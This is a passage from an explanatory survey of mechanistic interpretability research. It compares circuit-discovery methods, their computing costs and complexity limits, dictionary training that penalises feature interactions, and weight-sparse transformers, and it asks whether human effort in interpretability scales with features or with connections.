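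The same research group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 into what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia can now draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units have their own type of node, and selecting one shows the features and feature pairs that contribute most to where it attends. As in Kamath and colleagues' method, ranking the pairs keeps the display readable but doesn't reduce the number of pairs.

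### Can the number of pairs be reduced?

Jermyn and colleagues tried to remove the quadratic growth by training query-side and key-side features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. With 88 such features, a pair of tokens would have at most 88 terms instead of 7,744. But the simplest version couldn't reproduce the original attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more features didn't help.

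A less drastic option is to describe each head with a few independent components. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the QK circuit into interpretable low-dimensional parts, and a score is high when the query and key features line up within one of them. If four one-dimensional components were enough for a head, an analyst could list how strongly each feature contributes to each component, which takes 704 numbers per pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues think that most attention behaviours might fit in two to six dimensions, but that some may need nearly as many as the head has. Their multiple-choice head may need that many.

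In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 with a penalty on every link between tokens, while keeping its prediction error close to the original (a target of 3.50, compared with 3.48). Only 0.22% of the links remained active. In ten pruned attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original.

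The reduction is in the number of QK lists an analyst has to read, not in the number of feature pairs on each list. The lists also describe the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

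## How does computing time grow with the number of connections?

Tracing attention adds millions of terms to a graph, but a computer can calculate and rank them before a person reads any of them. The computing time depends less on the number of connections than on whether the method has to run the model separately for each one.

### Testing connections one at a time

The most direct way to test whether a connection matters is to cut it and see whether the output changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates this test, treating whole attention heads and MLPs as units. The user supplies prompts that show some behaviour and altered prompts that don't. ACDC works back from the output towards the input. For each connection, it swaps in the value from the altered prompt and runs the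 model, then removes the connection permanently if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. For prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC runs the model once per edge, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of units. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, while CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, has 1,640. CodeLlama-13B therefore has about ten times as many units but 120 times as many edges (3.9 million). In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) timed ACDC on GPT-2 small with 200 example sentences. It took 18,783 seconds (a little over five hours), or about 0.6 seconds per edge. At about 0.6 seconds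 per edge, CodeLlama-13B would take 26 days. But CodeLlama-13B is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, and if each run took a hundred times as long, the total would be about seven years.

### Estimating every connection at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model forwards on the original prompt and on the altered one, then backwards once. The backward pass gives the gradient at each edge, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as the edge's value changes. The estimate is:

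effect ≈ (altered value − original value) × gradient

If an edge carries 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is −0.4. In practice the values are vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product. The same three passes cover every edge, so a model with 120 times as many edges needs no extra passes, although each pass takes longer in a larger model. Syed and colleagues describe ACDC's computing time as growing exponentially with the number of units, but one test per edge gives quadratic growth.

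The estimates for individual edges are poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by replacing the values, and they were about twice as large as those effects. The formula assumes that the effect grows linearly as the original value changes to the altered one, but for the worst-estimated edges the effect levels off. Even so, ranking edges by these estimates recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This comparison depends on the quality of the hand-found circuits, which Syed and colleagues call imperfect.

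### Learning which connections to keep

Bhaskar and colleagues developed a third method, edge pruning, which gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the edge's original value is replaced by the altered value. The method adjusts all the numbers together during training, with a penalty for keeping edges, and rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end. Because the numbers change together, the method can keep edges that matter only in combination.

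The table compares the three methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each circuit keeps about 3.4% of the edges. The error measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, so a perfect match gives 0. Choosing between the two names at random gives 0.69.

| Method | Seconds, 200 examples | Seconds, 400 examples | Seconds, 100,000 examples | Error, 400 examples |
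|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 | 40,759 | not run | 0.88 |
| Attribution patching | 21 | 43 | 12,260 | 3.66 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 | 2,931 | 3,042 | 0.22 |

Edge pruning takes about the same time regardless of the number of examples, because its training was fixed at 3,000 steps. The other two methods go through every example, so attribution patching loses its speed advantage on large datasets.

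The methods also work in sequence. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution patching to discard the least promising edges, then edge pruning to choose among the rest. This took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for edge pruning alone, and the circuit was almost as accurate. The circuit also kept a group of heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. Attribution patching alone drops some of these heads when it has to discard most edges, because each head scores low individually. The team tested only one task on GPT-2 small.

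Edge pruning takes much more computing on a large model. Each run on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 H100 chips, or 1,120 chip-hours, compared with about 45 minutes on one chip for GPT-2 small. That is roughly 1,500 times as much computing for 120 times as many edges, even though the larger run processed far fewer examples. These figures don't separate the effect of the extra edges from the effect of running a bigger model across 32 chips. Memory use, however, does depend on the connections. An ordinary transformer adds each component's output to the residual stream and can then discard it. Edge pruning has to store every earlier output separately, because each later component reads its own mixture of them.

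The CodeLlama task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Edge pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges when the prompt gave instructions and one of 1,464 when it gave worked examples. Both circuits have less than one edge per head or MLP in the model, compared with between 5 and 9 in the Pythia circuits. The tasks differ and researchers choose how strongly to penalize edges, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the number of edges per head or MLP rises with model size. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part of the result, mainly a pair of heads that may work out the value of "a and b" in two steps.

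Another way to save computing is to score units instead of edges. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, learn one number per unit, for units ranging from whole blocks down to single neurons. Their method uses 5 to 10 times less memory than earlier ones. They point out that at neuron level, GPT-2 has 2.3 million edges between its first two MLPs alone, so learning a number for each edge quickly becomes impractical. However, the resulting list of important units doesn't show how they affect one another.

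### The cost of an attribution graph

The software computes an attribution graph's edges one target at a time. For each target feature, it runs a single backward pass from the direction the feature reads, with attention patterns and normalization frozen. This gives the target's sensitivity to the residual stream at every earlier layer and token. Multiplying that sensitivity by what each earlier feature writes there gives all the edges into the target. Ameisen and colleagues report that computing time grows linearly with the number of active features and that the backward passes take most of it.

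Analyzing a ten-token prompt with 880 active features takes about 880 passes, plus up to ten for the candidate outputs, and each pass yields around 280 edges. Testing the prompt's 244,000 edges separately would take 244,000 runs.

Even when computing time grows linearly with the number of active features, it grows faster than linearly with prompt length. A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many active features, and each backward pass covers ten times as many tokens, so the total work rises about a hundredfold, as does the number of edges. Storage also becomes a problem. The 1.8 billion edges of a thousand-token prompt would take up about 7 gigabytes at four bytes each. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues limit the computation by working back from the output through only the features that seem most influential so far, up to a set number.

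### The cost of the dictionary

Training the dictionary takes far more computing time than building a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, would take about 3,844 H100-hours, 18 times the 210 hours for the 2-million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The larger dictionary has 2.5 times as many features and trains on three times as much text, which together account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the model's size. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream is about 1.6 times as wide, so every direction takes more numbers to store. The model also has 42 layers instead of 26, and a cross-layer feature needs a separate output direction for each layer it writes to.

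Depth therefore increases the computation needed for each feature, but the number of connections between features isn't part of the calculation. Total training computation still grows faster than the number of features, because the team increases the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, and each step also takes more computation with a larger dictionary. Doubling the features for a given model would nearly quadruple the training computation. The number of possible connections grows at a similar rate, but for an unrelated reason.

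Some of this computing may be avoidable, because most features are inactive on any given token. Software that skipped inactive features could in principle reduce the computing by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but Ameisen and colleagues had not built it. The dictionary can also be reused, whereas the 1,120 chip-hours for CodeLlama-13B produced one circuit for one task.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

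None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit that works. Checking every candidate is impossible because each edge can be included or left out, so a graph with E edges has 2^E subgraphs. For GPT-2 small, that number has more than 9,600 digits.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examine whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the search. They study plain MLP networks and define a circuit as a set of neurons. In their basic problem, the algorithm receives a network, one input and a size limit, and has to find a set of neurons within the limit that gives the same output on that input as the whole network when all other neurons are set to zero. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed circuit quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one in a time that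 grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

The difficulty comes from interactions, because a neuron's contribution to the output of a real network depends on which other neurons are present. If every neuron added a fixed amount, an algorithm could rank them and keep the largest contributors.

The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast algorithms that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and fast algorithms for several weaker kinds of approximation.

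A hard problem can still be manageable if the difficulty comes entirely from a quantity that stays small. An algorithm that took 2^d × n² steps for a network with d layers and n neurons would be fine for a wide, shallow network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists even if all of the following are small together:

- the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and its largest weight and bias;
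- the circuit's depth, width, total size, numbers of inputs and outputs, and largest weight and bias.

For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000. The theorem means that neither looking only for small circuits nor making the network shallow removes this kind of growth, so depth isn't what makes the problem hard. Width isn't on the list because a network that is both shallow and narrow has few neurons, so a computer can try every subset.

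The hard problems involve choosing units that work together. By contrast, finding all the neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another is easy, because an algorithm can check each neuron separately. This resembles the labelling part of interpretability, where the work grows with the number of units.

### Why the worst case may not matter

The theorems concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find inconsistent or unfaithful circuits.

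A better reason for optimism is that researchers can look for a circuit that meets a weaker standard. Adolfi and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but may also contain many unnecessary neurons. The algorithm removes neurons in a fixed order and uses binary search to find the point at which the output changes. Each test halves the range, so a million neurons need only about 20 tests. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives useful results because it is well suited to this easier problem.

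Because the circuit problem for a single input is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a standard logic problem and use solvers that programmers have developed over decades. These solvers often work well.

Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem, because calculating every direct effect doesn't require searching for the best subset. Pruning the graph reintroduces that search, and ranking nodes by influence doesn't guarantee the smallest adequate explanation.

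### Circuits with guarantees

Most circuit-finding methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that provably match the model on every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. They connect the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, and a verification program bounds how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region. Like ACDC, the search removes one component at a time, but each removal needs a proof.

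The tests used four image datasets. The components are neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Each filter scans an image for one pattern. The last column gives the share of sample-tested circuits that stayed faithful over the whole region. For the proved circuits, this share is 100%.

| Images | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, proved | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Sampled circuits that hold |
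|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 2,971 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 | 612 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 | 991 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 0.01 | 180 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, so the main drawback of making circuits reliable is computing time, which rises by a factor of about 2,000 to 18,000. In every dataset, more than half of the ordinary circuits failed somewhere in the region, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs.

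The cost also depends on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log n proofs. Trying to remove each component once takes n proofs, and making sure that no remaining component can be removed on its own takes up to n². Even then, the circuit can contain unnecessary components. For example, if a circuit adds 5, 3 and −3, removing any one of these values changes the answer, but removing 3 and −3 together doesn't. Hadad and colleagues show that this can't happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions that guarantee that property.

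The networks are standard test models for verification software, and none is a language model. According to the paper, current verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Judging explanations by the length of a proof

Researchers can also use proofs to measure how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some value. Running the model on every possible input proves the exact accuracy, but it takes the most computing and requires no understanding of the model. An explanation of how the model works lets the proof cover many inputs at once. By their measure, an explanation is better when the proof takes less computing to check and the proven accuracy is closer to the true accuracy.

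Their test models are transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest number in a short list. There are 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models mostly attend to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof based on this explanation can consider the largest number, the last number and one other at a time, which leaves about 262,000 combinations. The team tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that described the model more faithfully gave tighter bounds.

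The main obstacle was what they call structureless error. To shorten a proof, they replaced a table of weights with a simple pattern, such as attention that rises with the size of the number, plus a remainder. The remainder looks like noise, so no explanation summarizes it. A proof can either check every entry in the remainder, which makes the proof long, or assume the worst possible value, which weakens the bound. These worst-case errors also compound when the model multiplies several tables together, even though the actual errors mostly cancel. Interference weights between features pose a similar problem. Each has little effect, but a proof can't ignore them. These models have only one layer, and in a deeper model each layer's remainders would feed into the next.

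## Can a model be described with fewer connections?

Researchers have tried to reduce the number of small connections, such as interference weights, that complicate an explanation. Some train the dictionary to prefer features that interact with few others, and some train the model itself with most of its weights at zero. Both kinds of experiment also test whether the number of active features determines the number of connections. It doesn't if the number of connections falls while the number of active features stays the same.

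A description with fewer connections isn't always simpler overall, because it may have more features to label, have a larger error, or require a less capable model. For example, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that *cross-layer transcoders* can rewrite a deep circuit as a sum of shallow ones that match its behaviour but obscure its steps.

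### Penalizing connections between dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder at the input of an MLP and another at its output give two lists of features, but ordinary training doesn't encourage each output feature to depend on only a few input features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two autoencoders together and add a penalty on the Jacobian. This is a table J with a row for each output feature and a column for each input feature. The entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes as input feature j changes. Training minimizes:

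loss = input error + output error + (λ / L0²) × Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The two errors measure how badly the autoencoders reproduce the model's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is a sum of absolute values, reducing an entry from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing one from 1.1 to 1.0. Training can therefore push weak connections almost to zero while keeping the strong ones.

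The method fixes L0 at 32 on each side, so the penalty can't work by switching features off. This also makes the calculation practical. With 32,000 features on each side, the full table has about a billion entries per token, but at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them join two active features. Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula for these entries. Training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary one.

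On Pythia-410m, autoencoders trained with the penalty had far fewer large entries in the Jacobian than ordinary autoencoders. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores for the features were about the same. The Jacobian was sparser for the trained model than for a copy with random weights, and the penalty also helped the trained model more. At least part of the sparsity therefore reflects something the model learned.

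A Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, so it could miss a connection that only a large change reveals. To check this, the team subtracted 1 from input features, whose median value was 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. However, the method covers only one MLP at a time, and the connections through attention remain as dense as before.

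### Cutting connections and measuring the damage

A sparser Jacobian doesn't establish that the model can work without the remaining weak connections. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, test this directly. For two dictionaries at different points in a model, their benchmark has the following steps:

1. Rank every connection by how strongly the earlier feature affects the later one.
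2. Keep only the n strongest connections, run the model, and measure how far its predictions move from those of the original model.
3. Repeat for many values of n, and calculate the area under the curve of damage against n.

A low score means a few connections are enough. The absolute score is the area, and the relative score is the area divided by the number of possible connections between the two dictionaries.

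Most of the tests used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Jacobian autoencoders beat ordinary ones by 24% and 10% at the two middle layers but did worse at the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues also scored the cut version against the uncut dictionaries instead of the original model. This largely removes reconstruction error from the result and shows where some of the complexity went. The table gives both scores for the third layer.

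| Penalty strength (λ) | Score against the original model | Score against the uncut dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 157,000 | 103,000 |
| 0.0033 | 142,000 | 71,000 |
| 0.0047 | 249,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | 403,000 | 9,500 |

A mild penalty improves both scores, but beyond a certain point the penalty moves complexity from the connections into the error. The strongest penalty makes the dictionaries' own connections about eleven times easier to cut, but the description then fits the model so poorly that the overall score is 2.6 times worse than with no penalty.

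### Reusing features from earlier layers

Many connections between ordinary dictionaries only carry a concept forward. If the dictionary for one layer has a single feature for plural nouns and the next has five narrower ones, the diagram has five connections even though the model has computed nothing new. Fillingham and colleagues designed Staircase autoencoders to avoid this. The first layer has one block of features, and each later layer keeps the earlier blocks and adds a new one, so a concept can keep the same feature as it passes through the model. At any layer, 55% to 75% of the active features came from earlier blocks.

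The published results show a relative improvement of about 60% over ordinary autoencoders when the two dictionaries sit on either side of an MLP and the residual stream that bypasses it. However, the totals for the small model contain an arithmetic error. The scores for its first two layers are in units of ten thousand and those for the last two are in units of a hundred thousand, and adding the printed figures without converting them gives exactly the published totals. The table also gives the totals converted to a common unit. The GPT-2 small results, which cover three of its layers, already use a single unit.

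| Test | Relative score, published | Relative score, common units | Absolute score, published | Absolute score, common units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, across an MLP | 60% better | 52% better | 19% better | 3% better |
| Small model, across a whole layer | 63% better | 72% better | 29% worse | 64% worse |
| GPT-2 small, across an MLP | 39% better | 39% better | 23% worse | 23% worse |

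(The same correction reduces the total advantage of Jacobian autoencoders from 8.5% to 1%.)

In the small model, the absolute score across an MLP was much better at the first layer and slightly worse at the other three. Across a whole layer, the absolute score was 65% to 126% worse at those three layers.

The two scores differ because Staircase dictionaries have more possible connections. Across an MLP they have twice as many, so a Staircase pair with the same damage as an ordinary pair would appear 50% better on the relative score, which accounts for nearly all of the 52%. Across a whole layer, they have 2 to 20 times as many. Fillingham and colleagues point out that either score can mislead, since inactive features improve the relative score and small, densely connected dictionaries do well on the absolute one. But an analyst has to read the connections that matter, whatever share of the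 possible ones they make up, so the absolute score better reflects the work of explaining the model. By that measure, Staircase autoencoders haven't reduced the number of connections that matter in GPT-2 small.

Staircase features may still save labelling work, because a feature that persists across layers needs only one label. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 Staircase features from GPT-2 small, people preferred the ordinary feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

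*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's active features, instead of reconstructing each layer's activity separately. Training works backwards from the output.

### One feature per neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives its penalty from compact proofs. A crosscoder is a dictionary with one set of features that reconstructs the activity of many layers at once. The study asks how large the gap between the crosscoder's version of a layer and the real one can become:

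error at layer l ≤ K × error at layer l−1 + transition error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The transition error is the difference between the crosscoder's version of this layer and the layer's output when it runs on the crosscoder's version of the previous layer. A proof can bound this error with little computation if it treats the features one at a time. This leaves out the error due to features acting together, which the researchers use as their measure of interaction.

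For an MLP, the method assigns each neuron to its dominant feature, the one that contributes most to its input on that token, and counts every other feature's contribution as error. A non-dominant feature's interaction is the size of its contribution times the size of the neuron's output weights, up to a constant factor. Suppose three features contribute 5, 1 and −0.5 to a neuron whose output weights have size 2. The interactions are 2 and 1, and the dominant feature supplies 5 / 6.5, or 77%, of the total input, measured by absolute value. The training penalty sums the sizes of the non-dominant contributions, here 1.5, and averages over neurons, layers and tokens.

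The researchers tested the penalty on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied 30% of a neuron's input on average. The penalty raised this to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The number of features stayed at 1,536.

They also deleted every contribution except the dominant one at each neuron. In the second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance it had with all its features, while an ordinary crosscoder kept 10%. The features remained about as easy to describe. Automated descriptions correctly identified 88% of the tokens on which a feature was active, compared with 90% without the penalty.

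Some of the complexity again moved into the error. With a penalty five times as strong, the second-layer reconstruction recovered only half as much of the model's performance as an ordinary crosscoder's, even when it used all the features. Reconstructions also recovered less in later layers, falling from over 90% of performance in the first layer to 13% in the last. Even with one feature per neuron, a layer can involve more than one feature, because different neurons can have different dominant features.

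The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error looked very similar across Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. If interactions became denser in larger models, concentrating each neuron's input on one feature should have increased reconstruction error more in those models. However, the crosscoders tested are tiny compared with the dictionaries of millions of features used for attribution graphs, and the concentration measure doesn't yet cover attention.

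### Training models with few weights

A dictionary describes a model that has already learned dense connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models limited to few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They lowered the share of weights allowed to remain over the first half of training, reaching about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

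The models learned to write Python code. To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of accuracy, replacing the activity of every unit outside the circuit with its average over the training text. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels (the single numbers that make up queries, keys and values), and places where a component reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. Its edges are nonzero weights. The team's interpretability score is the average number of edges in these circuits.

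Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same prediction error on ordinary code. Matching the prediction error matters, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply because it does less.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark, one detecting that it is a quotation mark and the other recording which type. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using 7 nodes and 4 edges. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested, and a second head turns the estimate into a yes-or-no decision. (The circuits have fewer edges than nodes partly because a value that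 travels unchanged along the residual stream doesn't pass through a weight.)

The bracket circuit led to a testable prediction. If the model averages over the text, a long list should dilute the signal and make a nested list look flat. The complete model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### How many connections does each unit have?

A circuit's edge count covers only the connections used for one task, but its units may have others that serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues therefore counted every edge attached to the main components of three circuits. The four components that close strings have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283, and the seven in a circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that an analyst who did not know the task could work out the string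 circuit by following its edges, but they expect this to be difficult for the other two.

The average is about 10 edges per component in the first case, 47 in the second and 14 in the third. In Anthropic's tiny one-layer model, an estimated 600 connections per unit provide most of the benefit. All three averages are far below that, though the units differ. Gao points out in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight-sparse models have no interference weights, and calls this the method's big advantage.

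These experiments also provide the clearest evidence that the number of connections can vary independently of the number of units. Gao and colleagues made models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. For example, a model with 1 million nonzero weights has an average of 100 per unit if it has 10,000 units, and 25 if it has 40,000. The wider models were more capable and easier to interpret. Adding units made the circuits smaller, whereas they would have grown if more units always brought more connections.

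The team compared models with the same number of layers, so the results don't show whether deeper models would also have small circuits. Most of their models have eight layers. They found the benefits on simple tasks, and expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works well.

### What sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on irregular patterns. Better software would help, but the team argues that even purpose-built chips couldn't make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because moving scattered weights takes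 extra wiring. They conclude that training sparse frontier models won't be feasible.

The method also stops working well above a certain size. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as a challenge. Even in smaller models, some concepts are still spread over several units that also have other functions.

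It is also disputed whether the circuits reflect the models' true computations. Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't. The pruning method could allow this because Gao and colleagues replace a deleted unit with its average activity. A stricter test would substitute any value the unit takes on ordinary text, and they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it. If the circuits omit units whose variation matters, part of the sixteenfold reduction comes from leaving out complexity that the test didn't detect. The successful prediction about long lists supports the account of the bracket circuit, but not every circuit has been tested this way.

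### Are the remaining connections understandable?

Fewer connections save less effort if each is still hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single MLP weights from four models can be explained. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that describes those tokens. They then restored the weight only on the tokens the program selected. The description passes if restoring the weight there recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It must also work on text the language model hasn't seen.

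| Model | Weights that pass |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The table excludes weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. Sparse training therefore seems to make the remaining connections easier to understand, as well as reducing their number. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. Many of these have very little effect on the model's predictions, and about a quarter of the weights that matter most in the sparse models do have a reliable short description. Describing when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what it does.

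### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Because frontier models will probably stay dense, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to stand in for an existing dense one. They added bridges, small learned maps that translate each layer's activity between the two models, and trained the sparse model to predict correctly when its layers are mixed with the dense model's.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one number in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model, which has four layers. When they altered the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string, the dense model became much more likely to close it with the wrong one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The two models therefore represent some of the same information, but two successful tests don't establish that the dense model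 computes with it in the same way. The bridges and their errors could also contain complexity that the sparse circuit lacks. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important topics such as deception, which would take less computing than explaining everything a model does.

### Other sparse models

Models lose less capability when only part of them is made sparse. Draye and colleagues retrained models with up to 7 billion parameters using the same method they applied to GPT-2, described in the discussion of attention. The models kept their original prediction error with about 0.4% of the links between tokens, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The models seem to have lost little capability, which suggests that much of the original attention was redundant.

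Other researchers limit the number of active units and leave the weights dense. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) inserts a sparse list of features before every MLP in models of 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The model computes each feature's direction from its index number instead of storing it, which avoids slowly loading a huge dictionary from memory. The larger models cost an estimated 8 to 14 times as much to train as dense ones of similar ability, far less than weight-sparse models cost. Later calculations can use only the features that pass through the bottleneck, so there is no separate dictionary with its own reconstruction error. But nothing limits how many of those features each MLP combines, so this approach makes the units clearer without necessarily reducing the number of connections.

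In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small five-layer models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons per layer and the number allowed to be active on each token. According to their fitted formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 per layer to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons per layer to keep the same prediction error. Five layers form 10 pairs, so the cut reduces the possible connections between active neurons in different layers from 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 to 640 on each token. There are about 2.3 times as many neurons to label, but 64 times fewer possible connections per token.

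In Korznikov and colleagues' main model, 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active. Of 15 test predictions, 14 needed no more than 50 neurons to reproduce, with a median of 12. They then trained a small dense MLP to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, and found that each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones.

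## Does human effort follow the number of features or the number of connections?

Sparse models show that the number of connections can fall while the number of units stays the same or rises. For anyone forecasting the human work of interpretability, this matters only if people spend their time on connections. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Explaining a behaviour means explaining every step of the computation that produces it.
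2. Each step is an edge between two features.
3. Larger or deeper models have more edges per feature.
4. Analysts can't explain edges in batches, so every edge takes time of its own.

If all four hold, human effort grows faster than the number of features, because in the formula N(a + bk), k (connections per feature) rises with model size and b (the effort per connection) doesn't fall to compensate.

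### Does an explanation need every step?

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and testing the description. They define understanding by what it allows people to do, such as predicting or controlling the network's behaviour. By that definition, an explanation can omit any interaction that makes no difference to the prediction.

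Many steps are easy to omit. Lindsey and colleagues call a large share of the active features and edges on a typical prompt "boring". When the prompt is an addition problem, these include the maths-prompt features that published diagrams leave out and many features that make the model more likely to output a number of any kind. None of them explains why Haiku answers 95 rather than 94, so an analyst can set them all aside at once.

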